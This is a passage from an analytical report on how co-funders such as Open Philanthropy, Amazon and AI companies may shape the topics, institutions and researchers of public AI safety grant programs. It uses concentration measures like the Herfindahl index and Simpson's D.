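That makes eight projects on control and physical systems, two on generative models and one on other machine learning. The least certain code is for the project Pennsylvania shares with Berkeley, because NSF's summary uses vocabulary from control but doesn't mention a robot or a vehicle. The Nebraska project's code would also be uncertain if Augusta's longer abstract didn't mention autonomous vehicles, robotics and industrial automation.

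The three second-round awards identified earlier barely change the mix of topics. New Hampshire's project is about robots that help older people, and the one at Georgia Tech and Cornell is about control. The Illinois team's NetSafe, on graph neural networks, belongs under other machine learning. Adding them brings the count to ten, two and two. But these three were found because universities and a specialist website publicized them, so they may not be typical of the round.

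*$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, the forum post that welcomed the program, listed NSF's sentence on inspecting the internal logic of trained models first among its examples of what was in scope. None of the 11 summaries mentions such work. The post's second example, monitoring for anomalies, matches the Wisconsin and Princeton projects and arguably the one at Pennsylvania and Berkeley. A short summary can leave out part of a project, so some team may be doing interpretability research that its summary omits. Still, if Open Philanthropy got the sentence on inspecting models into the call, it doesn't seem to have led to much interpretability research in the first round.

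Most of the portfolio looks like research NSF would have liked anyway. Michael Littman, an NSF division director, explained the program to Federal News Network, which described it as an attempt to apply safety lessons from bridges and airplanes to software. The grantees' report on their February 2025 meeting, *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Durrett and colleagues, 2025), calls the safety of autonomous systems for control and robotics the "catalyst" for SLES. NSF was also funding the subject through CAREER, its program for early-career faculty. CPS-VO's *High-Assurance Design of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Contracts* describes a CAREER award to Pierluigi Nuzzo for research on designing safe vehicles, robots and factory lines that use machine learning.

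The argument that the partners influenced the awards depends on the other three projects. If robotics really was the catalyst, NSF alone might have called only for robotics research, and the partners could be the reason the program covered ChatGPT at all. Harvard's project has "Near and Long Term" in its title, which is close to how Open Philanthropy's grantees talk about AI risk. However, ChatGPT was already out by spring 2023, so a general call for AI safety research would very likely have attracted proposals about it.

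### Open Philanthropy's own grants

If a partner pulled a program toward its own interests, the program's awards should fall between those the agency and the partner each fund alone. Open Philanthropy recommended $15.7 million for alignment research with deep learning systems and lists 23 recipients by research direction. Eight work on truthful and honest AI, seven on enhancing human feedback, five on interpretability, and two on measuring and forecasting risks, while one, Chelsea Finn of Stanford, is listed under "other".

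Comparing this list with SLES requires assuming that the 15 grants on truthful AI and human feedback concern language models and that the other eight belong under other machine learning. This is crude, because you can't tell from a research direction what kind of system someone studies, and Finn is well known for teaching robots. CPS is convenient for the agency's end of the scale because it requires every project to have a physical component, so its share of physical systems is 100 percent under this codebook.

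| Portfolio | Control and physical systems | Generative and language models | Other machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPS, by rule | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SLES, first round | 73% | 18% | 9% |
| Open Philanthropy's grants | 0% | 65% | 35% |

The distance between SLES and CPS is 0.27, and the distance between SLES and Open Philanthropy's grants is 0.73. In an exact permutation test of the second distance, about one in 10,000 of the possible ways to divide the 34 projects between the two portfolios gives a distance that large. CPS and Open Philanthropy's grants are at the maximum distance of 1, which is also the sum of the other two distances. With this measure, the distances add up exactly only if every category's share in SLES lies between its shares in CPS and in Open Philanthropy's grants. SLES is therefore about a quarter of the way from CPS to Open Philanthropy's grants.

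Unlike CPS, SLES did not require projects to have a physical component. Almost any AI program without that rule would fund topics somewhere between those of CPS and those of a list of language model grants, with or without a partner. SLES's position between the two is therefore weak evidence that its partner influenced the topics it funded.

Comparing SLES with a different set of projects could reverse the result. Suppose that a fifth of RI's safety projects concerned physical systems, two-fifths language models and two-fifths other machine learning. These shares are invented, but plausible for a program that covers all of AI. RI's distance from Open Philanthropy's grants would then be only 0.25, compared with 0.73 for SLES, so SLES would seem to have moved away from its partner. The better test would compare SLES with the machine learning projects from Formal Methods in the Field, whose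 call is the closest to that of SLES, but someone would first have to code those projects.

A partner may also want a co-funded program to support different research from its own grants. Open Philanthropy could already fund language model research directly, and the $15.7 million was about three times its contribution to SLES. It might have joined NSF specifically to reach control theorists who would never have applied to a philanthropy. If so, a portfolio with many robotics projects would be a success for Open Philanthropy, and the difference between that portfolio and its own grants would not be evidence against its influence.

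The comparison also depends on which grants represent the partner. Open Philanthropy's broader list for potential risks from advanced AI includes a chip export control initiative, training bootcamps and $5.4 million for an AI governance initiative at Oxford. SLES, a program for computing research, would be unlikely to have funded these. Including them would make every NSF program look very different from Open Philanthropy, so a list of research grants is fairer.

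### Splitting and merging categories

The most debatable decision in the SLES codebook was to put reinforcement learning with robots. Researchers in control often study it, but so do the companies that build chatbots, and people who worry about advanced AI have written about it for years. Suppose the codebook grouped it with generative models instead, under "methods behind advanced AI". The three projects with reinforcement learning in their titles would move, and the count would change from eight, two and one to five, five and one. SLES would then be 0.45 from Open Philanthropy's grants instead of 0.73, without a word of any project changing. (CPS would need recoding too, since some of its projects presumably use reinforcement learning.)

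Merging two categories can never increase the distance between portfolios. If one portfolio has more work on robots and the other has more on power systems, the differences partly cancel once both subjects count as "physical systems". If the same portfolio has more of both, merging changes nothing. If every category is merged into "AI safety", the distance is zero. Splitting a category can never reduce the distance, so an analyst can produce a large difference by dividing categories finely enough.

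Fine categories also create distance by chance. If a field had 20 equally common topics, two sets of 11 projects drawn at random from it would be about 0.64 apart on average, which on its own could look like a strong influence. The permutation test accounts for this because the shuffled piles have the same 20 categories and are just as far apart.

Counting the awards with two or three versions of the codebook, all fixed beforehand, would show whether a result holds under reasonable changes to the categories. For SLES, one version could group reinforcement learning with robots, another could group it with generative models, and a third could give it its own category. In every version, most SLES projects are about control, physical systems or reinforcement learning, but how similar the program looks to Open Philanthropy depends heavily on the version.

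### FAI and Amazon's products

Amazon's interests are easier to guess than a philanthropy's, since the company sells things. The question for FAI is whether its awards favor technologies that Amazon uses, such as speech and language software, computer vision and online selling. NSF (2021) announced 11 awards in one cohort. In its announcement of the 13 awards of 2022, Amazon Science, the company's research website, gives the total for the first two cohorts as 21, so the first must have had ten. As an illustration, these are main codes for the later two:

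| Main subject | 2021 | 2022 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, speech, vision or online selling | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Health, justice, education, hiring or public services | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| General methods and theory | 3 | 5 | 8 |

A third of the projects deal with technologies close to Amazon's business. One aims to make speech recognition work for people with regional accents or disabilities, which would be useful for Amazon's voice assistant. Another is about fairness in auctions, pricing and marketing. But Bowling Green State University's project, which explains risk scores to young people in the juvenile justice system, has no obvious benefit to Amazon.

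The third also depends on the codebook. One of the 2021 projects develops language software that makes legal documents easier to understand, and a 2022 project at the University of Maryland works on machine translation for people who need health care or a job. The table counts both as language technology. If the codebook gave priority to purpose, both would move to the second row, and Amazon's technologies would fall from eight projects to six, or 25 percent.

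An award's classification also depends on the source text. NSF's list of the 2022 awards has only titles and universities. A coder using that list would classify "Fair Representation Learning" as general methods, because the title doesn't include the application, face recognition.

The amounts listed in Amazon's announcement for the 13 awards of 2022 add up to about $6.3 million. The four projects in the first row received 26 percent of that money, slightly less than their 31 percent share of the awards. The announcement gives a total of up to $9.5 million. The remaining third is probably Amazon's contribution, though some of it could be grants to partner universities. If Amazon paid a larger fraction of the projects it liked, the 26 percent would be too low.

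None of this shows that Amazon changed the awards. NSF listed natural language understanding and computer vision in the scope of the 2021 call, alongside criminal justice and education, so applicants could be expected to work on all of them. Judging whether a third is high would require classifying by topic both the awards of the accountable-software program (FAI's comparator) and the research grants that Amazon makes by itself.

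### The British awards

Most of the 20 Systemic Safety Grants have titles clear enough to sort them into the UK AI Security Institute's seven themes. By this illustrative count, seven projects concern high-stakes fields such as medicine, finance and law. Three are about workers, three about the security of AI infrastructure, two about false information, two about privacy, two about how AI agents interact, and one about how AI should make hard choices. The University of East Anglia's "BRA(AI)N" project, on resilience and accountability, is counted under high-stakes fields mostly because no other theme fit.

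Only the last three of the 20 are mainly about how AI systems themselves behave. A broader count could also include the studies of AI agents in operating systems and in telecom networks, for a total of five.

For the Alignment Project, public descriptions identify at least 11 of the 60 awards. The UK AI Security Institute described three, university departments another three, and the ELLIS Institute its own. Brooks summarized the four Canadian ones, including Linglong Kong's work on whether corrective training is a trustworthy safety mechanism and Yonatan Kahn's use of simulated physics data to study how AI learns. Sorted by the program's own research areas, they look like this:

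| Research area | Awards | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Economic theory and game theory | 3 | Bergemann and Morris; Smolin and Dworczak; Jin |
| Learning theory | 3 | Silverstein and Ganguli; Stanford's model of dangerous training; Kahn |
| Post-training | 2 | Kong; Stanford's study of honest preferences |
| Probabilistic methods | 1 | Jiang |
| Benchmarks and evaluation | 1 | ELLIS Institute |
| No clear match | 1 | LawZero |

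All 11 projects study the behavior of AI systems, compared with three to five of the 20 systemic projects. If topics are divided into two categories, behavior and everything else, the distance between the programs is 0.75 to 0.85. That is very large, but expected, because AISI reserved one program for society's resilience and the other for the models.

The mix of topics within the Alignment Project is more informative about its partners. Seven of the 11 awards are in economics, learning theory or probability, which fits OpenAI's argument that outside researchers should do more theoretical work. However, OpenAI seems to have been describing the program it had joined, since the example topics in its announcement, from computational complexity to cognitive science, are all headings from AISI's 2025 list. The 11 awards are also a poor sample, since four are included only because Canada's contribution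 was reserved for Canadians and the Canadian funder wrote about them.

The UK AI Security Institute told readers of LessWrong that it had deliberately chosen areas the AI safety community "currently underrates". This suggests that it wasn't just adopting the priorities of the philanthropies and companies that had paid for much of the field. But it also said that some areas on its list had more detail because it "or our collaborators" had focused on them, and it referred applicants to other lists of ideas, including one from Anthropic, a partner since the launch. An applicant could therefore have taken a topic from Anthropic's list without any further action by Anthropic.

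*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) may come from another award. It acknowledges both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025). Work with two such funders belongs in both the co-funded portfolio and the philanthropy's own, which makes the portfolios look more alike even if neither funder influenced the other. The paper also cites a March 2026 OpenAI post on how well alignment midtraining generalizes, published after AISI announced its awards in February. Classifying the award by the paper instead of the original proposal could therefore make the co-funded portfolio look closer to OpenAI's research than it was when AISI selected it.

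The AI companies' own grants are a test of the earlier guess that the companies would prefer research on misuse by others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, reports more than $5 million for 11 grantees in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The grants followed calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content. Three of those four subjects are mainly about what people might do with AI, which fits the guess. None of the 11 Alignment Project awards is mainly about misuse, although Bei Jiang's project on rare failures includes users who get around a model's safeguards. At least three of the solely public Systemic Safety Grants are mainly about misuse: the two on false information and one on software that works out where a photo was taken.

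The Alignment Project's awards focus less on misuse than those of AISI's public program, which puts them further from the awards of the companies' AI Safety Fund. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the companies steered the project toward misuse, because AISI had limited it to research on misaligned AI. The companies' interests also extend beyond misuse. For example, one AI Safety Fund grant went to Apollo Research, a safety organization, to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, which the Alignment Project could have funded under its own call.

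Canada may offer a cleaner comparison because the same research organization, CIFAR, handled both kinds of award. In *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, Brooks (2025) reports ten projects at $100,000 each, funded by the Canadian government and announced eight weeks before the Alignment Project opened. These grants come from almost the same year as the four Canadian Alignment Project awards, and two coders could classify all 14 projects in a morning. A later government-funded cohort would be a worse choice because CIFAR devoted it to social and ethical questions, such as information integrity and AI literacy, which would make the Alignment Project awards look unusually technical.

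## Comparing how concentrated awards are among institutions

Canada's contribution to the Alignment Project paid for four awards at two universities, Toronto and Alberta. Institutional concentration is the degree to which a program's awards go to few institutions. A co-funder could increase it by favoring universities it already knows, or reduce it by supporting institutions that the public body rarely funds. When programs make so few awards, the choice of measure and counting rule can determine which program looks more concentrated.

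### Three measures

All three measures start from each institution's share of the awards. A university that leads two of 11 projects has a share of 2/11, or 18 percent. The simplest measure adds up the shares of the k largest winners:

top-k share = s₁ + s₂ + … + s_k

Adajar, Berndt and Conti (2019), in *The Surprising Hybrid Pedigree of Measures of Diversity and Economic Concentration*, list weaknesses of the top-k share. The choice of k is arbitrary, and the share doesn't reflect how awards are divided among the top k institutions. It also stays the same whether the remaining awards go to ten institutions or 10,000.

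The Herfindahl index uses every winner's share:

H = Σ sᵢ²

Economists use H to judge whether a few companies dominate a market. H is 1 if one institution wins every award and 1/n if n institutions win equal shares. Its reciprocal, 1/H, is therefore the number of equal winners that would produce the same value, which is four when H is 0.25. But H is also about 0.25 when one institution wins 48 percent of the awards and 14 others split the rest equally. H depends on both the number of winners and how unequal their shares are, and a single value can't separate the two.

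The Gini coefficient, best known from studies of income, measures only inequality:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of awards institution i won, n is the number of institutions, and x̄ is the average number of awards per institution. G is 0 when all institutions have the same number of awards. As Adajar and colleagues note, this means G is the same for a market with one company as for a market with a thousand equal ones.

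For grants, the Gini coefficient also depends on whether the institutions that won nothing are included. If the Alignment Project's 60 awards had gone to 60 different institutions, G would be 0 among the winners but 0.87 among all 466 institutions that applied, because 406 of them would have won nothing.

### SLES and the Systemic Safety Grants

NSF names the institutions in each of its 11 first-round SLES projects, as does the UK AI Security Institute for its 20 Systemic Safety projects. In the counts below, which illustrate the method, the lead is the first institution named.

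In SLES, the University of Pennsylvania leads two projects and nine other universities lead one each. The squared counts sum to 2² + 9 × 1² = 13, so H is 13/11², or 13/121. In the Systemic Safety Grants, Oxford leads three projects, Edinburgh and King's College London lead two each, and 13 other organizations lead one each. The squared counts sum to 9 + 4 + 4 + 13 = 30, so H is 30/20², or 30/400.

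| Measure, by lead institution | SLES, first round | Systemic Safety Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Awards | 11 | 20 |
| Lead institutions | 10 | 16 |
| Share of the top three | 36% | 35% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.107 | 0.075 |
| Gini coefficient among winners | 0.08 | 0.17 |

The co-funded program looks more concentrated than the solely public one by the Herfindahl index but less concentrated by the Gini coefficient. Their top-three shares are almost equal.

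The Herfindahl result comes mostly from the number of awards. With 11 awards, SLES would have had an H of 1/11, or 0.091, even if each had gone to a different university, and its actual value is only slightly higher. With 20 awards, the lowest possible value is 0.05.

There is an old correction for this. Simpson (1949), in *Measurement of Diversity*, was interested in populations sorted into groups, and ecologists now use his index for species in a habitat. He interpreted the sum of squared shares as the probability that two individuals drawn at random belong to the same group. In a small sample, the plain formula overstates that probability because it allows an individual to be paired with itself. Simpson's estimator counts only pairs of different individuals:

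D = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1)

For grants, nᵢ is the number of awards institution i leads and N is the total number. D is the chance that two different awards, picked at random, have the same lead institution. In SLES, only Pennsylvania contributes to the sum, so D is 2/110, or about 0.018. In the Systemic Safety Grants, Oxford contributes 6 and the other two repeat winners contribute 2 each, so D is 10/380, or about 0.026, which reverses the earlier order and makes the Systemic Safety Grants the more concentrated program.

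The two measures are related by a simple formula:

H = 1/N + (1 − 1/N) × D

For SLES, 0.091 of the 0.107 comes from the first term, which depends only on the number of awards. Drawing fewer projects from the same program also shows the problem. If 11 of the 20 systemic projects were drawn at random, their Herfindahl index would average about 0.115, which is higher than that of SLES.

*Note on the Bias in the Herfindahl Based on Count Data* (Hall, 2005) proposes a simple correction for a similar problem with small counts in patent data. Its abstract describes the bias as downward, which is correct for 1 − H, a common measure of how widely patent citations are spread, but H itself is biased upward.

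The corrected figures are still sensitive to single awards. The 11 SLES awards form 55 pairs, and only one pair, the two Pennsylvania projects, has the same lead institution. If one of those projects had gone to a university with no other award, D would have been 0. If Pennsylvania had won a third award in place of one of the single winners, D would have been 0.055, twice the British figure. Eleven systemic projects chosen at random would contain about 1.4 such pairs on average, close to the one pair in SLES, so there is no good evidence that the two programs differ in how concentrated their awards are.

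H and D describe only the awards that were made, so neither measures co-funder influence. The two programs also drew on different countries. Only British organizations could lead a systemic project, and Britain has far fewer research universities than the United States, so two British awards are more likely to go to the same university, regardless of who funds them.

Comparing SLES with another NSF program avoids the difference in countries. Of the 13 awards that NSF announced in 2022 for its fairness program with Amazon (FAI), the University of Maryland led two and 11 other universities led one each. H is 15/169, or 0.089, and D is 2/156, or 0.013. SLES has one shared pair in 55 and FAI has one in 78, which are too few to tell whether a company and a philanthropy have different effects.

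### Partners, money and departments

Counting only lead institutions leaves out many of the people who do the research. Berkeley, for example, leads none of the 11 SLES projects but is a partner in two. Counting each named institution once per project gives SLES 18 project roles across 15 institutions, and the Systemic Safety Grants 30 roles across 25.

Full counting gives a three-university project three times the weight of a project at one university. Fractional counting divides each project among its partners. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) similarly adjusts each institution's credit for a paper by its share of the authors. Dividing grants equally is cruder, since one partner may do most of the work, but it requires only a list of the institutions.

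| Counting rule | SLES: H | Systemic: H | SLES: D | Systemic: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead institution only | 0.107 | 0.075 | 0.018 | 0.026 |
| All partners, one count each | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| All partners, fractional counts | 0.081 | 0.060 | 0.018 | 0.021 |

When each partner gets one count, SLES is more concentrated even after the correction. Berkeley now appears twice, and so does Illinois, which leads one project and is a partner in another. Most of the extra names on the British list, such as Seabot Maritime and Queensland University of Technology, appear only once. With fractional counts, the order reverses again, and the British list is more concentrated.

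(The fractional D is the chance of a match when one institution is picked at random from each of two different awards. The D for full counting compares all pairs of places, including partners on the same project, which can't match. Leaving those pairs out gives 0.021 for SLES and 0.017 for the Systemic Safety Grants, so the order is the same.)

Three defensible rules for counting awards give two different answers, so an analyst should choose the rule before seeing the result. Lead counting suits questions about whom reviewers trusted to run a project, and fractional counting is better for questions about where the research takes place.

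Concentration can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured by money or by number of awards, especially in the Alignment Project, whose grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If ten universities each won one grant, nine at the minimum and one at the maximum, H would be 0.1 by number of awards. By money, the largest winner would have 69 percent of the total and H would be 0.49, about the same as if two winners had equal shares. Simpson's correction doesn't carry over directly to money, because reviewers award pounds in large bundles rather than one at a time.

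Payment records may also show money at the wrong institution. UK AISI pays each Alignment Project grant to the host organization, which then pays any collaborators. A list of payments would show the lead institution with all of the money, even if half of it went to collaborators. NSF often makes separate grants to the partners in a joint project, so a comparison by money could make the Alignment Project look more concentrated just because of how it pays.

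Awards can also be counted by department instead of by university. Stanford MS&E, the university's management science and engineering department, reports that Benjamin Van Roy won one Alignment Project grant and that John Duchi leads another. Two Stanford physicists, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, won a third. Stanford therefore has three awards, but there may be no department with more than one. Duchi belongs to both statistics and electrical engineering, so a count by department would need a rule for people with two departments. Counting this way makes sense if the worry is that one research group gets all the awards, but neither the SLES list nor the systemic list includes departments.

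One could also combine campuses. Counting Berkeley and UCLA as a single University of California would raise the D for SLES with all partners from 0.020 to 0.033. Using the same definition of an institution for both portfolios is more important than finding the perfect one.

The Alignment Project's full list of awardees would allow the same calculation for all 60 awards, but only 11 are publicly described. Of those, Stanford leads three, Toronto and Alberta lead two each, and four other institutions lead one each, which gives a D of 0.091, about five times that of SLES. These 11 are a poor substitute for the full list because they are known largely through a Stanford department and a Canadian funder that wrote about their own winners, which alone would produce clusters. D for all 60 awards is at least 0.003, its value if Stanford, Toronto and Alberta won no other awards and no other institution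 won more than one, but it could be much higher.

AISI set no limit on how many distinct applications a host organization could submit to the Alignment Project, so a large university could submit dozens. A limit would probably have reduced concentration even if reviewers' preferences had stayed the same.

### Choosing a baseline

An even spread, in which every institution has the same chance of an award, is a poor baseline for concentration because some institutions submit far more proposals than others. A small college with two computer scientists won't submit as many as Michigan, so it shouldn't be expected to win as often. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), NSF's statistical arm, surveyed 925 American universities and colleges that do research. If each had an equal chance, the probability that two awards share a lead institution would be 1/925, or about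 0.001. Against that baseline, SLES, at 0.018, would look 17 times too concentrated.

The best baseline for the concentration of awards is the concentration of proposals. Suppose a program receives 100 proposals, 20 from one university and one each from 80 others. The probability that two random proposals come from the same university is 380/9,900, or 0.038. If the awards have the same D, the reviewers treated all the universities alike, even though the awards are three times as concentrated as they would be if spread evenly among the 81 universities.

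For the Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published only totals, which are not enough to show whether awards were more concentrated among institutions than applications were. The UK government counted only eight countries among the winners. A random choice of 60 applications would have covered about 32 of the 42 applicant countries if each had sent the same number, but a few countries may well have sent most of the applications, and some may have sent only one. A count of applications by institution would settle the question, and AISI could publish it without naming any rejected researcher.

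Comparing winners with applicants misses any effect a co-funder has on who applies. If a co-funder's name attracts proposals from the universities it already works with, those universities will be common among both applicants and winners, and the comparison will show no difference. Comparing the awards with the whole field would reveal this effect, since the field includes people who never applied.

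Research spending is one rough stand-in for the field. Based on institutional totals from NCSES's *Total and federally financed higher education R&D expenditures at higher education institutions*, the chance that two random research dollars were spent at the same university in fiscal year 2024 is about 0.009. If SLES had distributed its 11 awards in proportion to spending, the expected number of pairs of awards at the same university would be about 0.5, and the chance of at least one such pair would be about 40 percent, so the single pair in SLES is unremarkable.

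Total spending favors universities with medical schools, however. NCSES's *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026) notes that 28 of the 30 biggest spenders have one. Computer and information sciences made up about 3 percent of all university research spending. Carnegie Mellon, a leading computer science university, ranks 71st in total spending.

Publications are closer to the subject. ETO's *AI safety*, a set of publication counts from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, ranks Carnegie Mellon first among all organizations, with 646 articles from 2019 to 2024. The next American universities are MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Georgia Tech. Of these five, only Berkeley appears in the first round of SLES, and only as a partner.

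It is a little surprising that none of the five universities led an award on the list of 11, but this is far from conclusive evidence that SLES avoided the field's leaders, particularly since SLES drew so heavily on control theory. The five account for about a fifth of the American articles, ignoring papers they wrote together. If awards followed publications, a list of 11 would have no lead from any of them about 9 percent of the time. Georgia Tech also received a grant in the second round.

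The publication baseline depends on the definition of AI safety. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that the field has no authoritative definition and that ETO had to write its own. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on LessWrong, assigned each paper to the organization that seemed to have led it. The top three were MATS, a fellowship program for AI safety researchers (48 papers), the Canadian institute Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). None of the five American universities is in the top three.

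A baseline should also leave out organizations that couldn't apply. Companies account for 37 percent of the safety papers that *Real-World Gaps* credits to universities and companies. Company papers belong in a baseline for the Alignment Project, which let companies apply, but not in one for SLES, which didn't.

### Federal and philanthropic money

The 30 American universities that spent the most on research accounted for 42 percent of all university research spending in fiscal year 2024, and NCSES found about the same share in the two years before. In the first round of SLES, institutions from that group led six of the 11 projects, or 55 percent. When every partner is counted, they held seven of 18 places, or 39 percent. SLES was therefore more concentrated at the top than university research in general if only lead institutions are counted, but slightly less concentrated if partners are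 included.

The geographic pattern has also been stable. Gowder, writing for the innovation-policy nonprofit SSTI, calculated that five states had 38 percent of university research spending in fiscal year 2010 and 39 percent in 2024. Over longer periods, the evidence conflicts. *Patterns of Research Funding Across Research Subjects* (2026) cites one study that found falling inequality among 1,971 universities between 2000 and 2013, and another that found rising inequality since 1985. A comparison between an FAI round from 2019 and a public program from 2025 could therefore reflect a general trend, though the trend would probably be small over so few years.

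The largest study comparing the concentration of philanthropic and federal funding is *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási, 2022). It used American tax forms to identify 926,124 grants, worth $208 billion, among organizations involved in science and higher education from 2010 to 2019. The top 200 recipients got about a third of the philanthropic grants but 80 percent of the grants from NIH and NSF.

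By number of grants, then, philanthropy is much less concentrated than government funding, but the distribution of money across recipients looked nearly the same for both. Most of the philanthropic money therefore still went to a limited number of large institutions. Many of the grants also had nothing to do with research, since only 30 to 40 percent of the money donated to universities is specifically for that purpose.

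Philanthropic money is clearly more local. About 35 percent of the grants and 49 percent of the dollars stayed in the donor's home state. Shekhtman and colleagues would expect 5 percent of grants to stay if location made no difference. For grants specifically for research, the figures were lower, at 24 percent of grants and 35 percent of dollars. Even 27 large foundations with an explicit mission to advance science, many of which use formal calls open to everyone, gave an average of 30 percent of their money in their own state.

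*Funding CRISPR* (2020), a narrower study of who paid for academic research on the gene-editing technology, suggests the opposite about concentration. Government money was widespread, while many philanthropies funded work led by one scientist, Feng Zhang. The study relied on the acknowledgments in published papers, which don't show how much each funder contributed. It may still be a better guide to AI safety than the tax data, because it covers a single young field instead of every college that receives a donation.

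A donor's local ties could have affected SLES awards only through NSF's review. Open Philanthropy is based in San Francisco, and California universities led one of the 11 projects (9 percent) and held three of the 18 places (17 percent). California has about 12 percent of the country's university research spending, so there is no sign of the local preference that is common among foundations. No university in Washington State, where Amazon is based, led a 2022 FAI award, but this means little because, based on its share of research spending, the state would be expected to lead only about 0.2 of the 13 awards.

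Philanthropies also tend to keep funding the same institutions. Shekhtman and colleagues found that 69 percent of funding relationships continued the following year, and that those already seven years old had a nearly 90 percent chance of continuing. Harvard, Pennsylvania and Illinois each led both a 2022 FAI award and a first-round SLES project. A random SLES award and a random 2022 FAI award share a lead institution with a probability of 4/143, or 0.028, compared with 0.018 for two random SLES awards. The programs had different co-funders, so the repeated winners more likely reflect NSF's review process and the size of the universities that apply to NSF, which the programs had in common, than the co-funders' preferences.

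## Comparing the researchers who are funded

The University of Pennsylvania led two of the 11 first-round SLES projects, one under Rajeev Alur, a veteran of formal methods, and the other under Nikolai Matni, who works on control and robotics. Counting by university records these as a repeat win and can't show whether either researcher had any connection with Open Philanthropy before NSF picked their projects. To find that out, an analyst has to build a profile of each grantee from public records.

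### What to record about each researcher

| Trait | Public source | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Career stage | CV, university page | The page gives today's job, not the one held when applying |
| Home discipline | Department, doctorate, journals | Some people belong to two departments |
| Earlier work on AI safety | Publication databases | Recent papers are missing, and definitions change |
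| Earlier public grants | NSF Award Search and its British counterparts | A researcher who moves may get a new award number |
| Earlier grants from the co-funder, or employment by it | The co-funder's grants database, CVs | Many entries name a university but no researcher |
| Type of employer | Award lists | A university may lead a project that includes companies |

CPS-VO's biography of Kyriakos Vamvoudakis, the Georgia Tech control theorist with a second-round SLES award, mentions both a 2018 CAREER award for early-career faculty and an endowed chair. The comparison depends on his career stage when he applied. CPS-VO also lists the posters and lead researchers for the 2025 meeting of the comparator, NSF's Cyber-Physical Systems program (CPS). By an illustrative count, 32 of the 133 posters present CAREER projects. SLES had no track for junior faculty, so including those projects would make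 the SLES grantees look unusually senior.

Matching researchers by name can lead to errors. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* misspells Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford as "Hashimo", so an exact search for his name finds nothing. Searching by surname alone can give false matches, and adding the university does not always prevent them. Sharon Li, who works on SLES, and Yin Li, who is on the CPS list, are both at Wisconsin.

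Earlier work on AI safety is the hardest trait to code because researchers define the field differently. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for including all efforts to prevent or reduce harm from AI, such as work on bias, misinformation and privacy. The researchers at the SLES grantees' meeting had no single definition. *Science of Safe AI* groups their definitions by whether safety concerns the state of the system (a drone never hits the ceiling), attackers, or the people who interact with it. A ten-year-old paper on keeping drones away from ceilings may well not contain the words "AI safety", and a keyword search would then class its author as new to the subject. A better method is to write down one narrow and one broad definition and apply both to old and new papers.

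Databases also lag behind new publications. Georgetown's counts of AI safety articles, used earlier as a baseline for institutions, cover 2019 to 2024, so they would not include a first safety paper from the spring of 2025, a few months before the Alignment Project opened.

### Earlier grants from Open Philanthropy

These profiles are most useful for checking whether SLES funded people whom its partner, Open Philanthropy, had already funded. Only Open Philanthropy grants made before February 27, 2023, when NSF posted the call, should count, because Open Philanthropy may have discovered later grantees by reading their SLES proposals.

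The 2022 alignment grant used earlier to compare topics is a convenient list of ties because it names its recipients. That comparison used Open Philanthropy's version of the list from March 2024, which has 23 names. Good Ventures' version from May 2025 covers the same grant but adds Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion and raises the total by about $900,000. It still gives the grant's date as April 2022, so the date doesn't prove that everyone on the list had money before the SLES call.

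None of the 24 is a known SLES lead. Seven of the 11 first-round leads can be checked against the list by name. Three of those names come from university articles and four from the talks on the agenda that Penn Engineering's ASSET Center published. Speakers are not always leads, so those four need checking in NSF Award Search. The list has nobody from Harvard or UCLA, which rules out two more leads unless someone had moved. The remaining two leads are at Princeton and Michigan, where the only possible matches are Ruth Fong, whose grant was for interpretability, and Michael Wellman, whose grant was for measuring and forecasting risks. Neither subject resembles the SLES project at the same university.

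The CPS posters, used for comparison, list 123 different lead researchers. One of them, Bo Han of George Mason University, appears with an award whose title begins "SLES:", so Han belongs in the co-funded group.

| Group | People | On the 2022 list |
|---|---|---|
| First-round SLES leads | 11 | Probably 0, at most 2 |
| Grantee speakers at the SLES meeting, both rounds | 21 | 0 |
| CPS poster leads, without Han | 122 | 0 |

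Formal Methods in the Field would be a closer match than CPS. The CPS awards also span several years, but limiting the list to awards from around 2023 would still leave the count at zero.

Matching by university would have given a very different answer. Princeton, Michigan, Illinois and Berkeley each have someone on the 2022 list, and six of the 11 SLES projects include at least one of those universities. This would count as a 55 percent overlap even if no researcher appeared in both groups.

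The SLES numbers are small, though. Even if a tenth of the people NSF chose for SLES were typically on the list, a group of 21 would include no one on the list about 11 percent of the time. The list also covers only one grant, while Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* counted more than 320 grants in that area by 2025.

A full test would start from Good Ventures' *Grants Database*, which anyone can download. It had 2,119 grants, with columns for the title, organization, topic, date and amount, but none for the researcher. A 2021 grant for course development at Berkeley has Jacob Steinhardt's name in the title but "Forecasting" as its topic, so a search restricted to AI risk would miss it. The entry for a grant to Stanford for its AI Index lists no researcher. Open Philanthropy's later records list "Daniel Kang" as the organization for one grant, although Kang had appeared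 under the University of Illinois in 2022. Missed grants would make the overlap look too low for both SLES and CPS, which is another reason to compare the two rather than rely on either figure alone.

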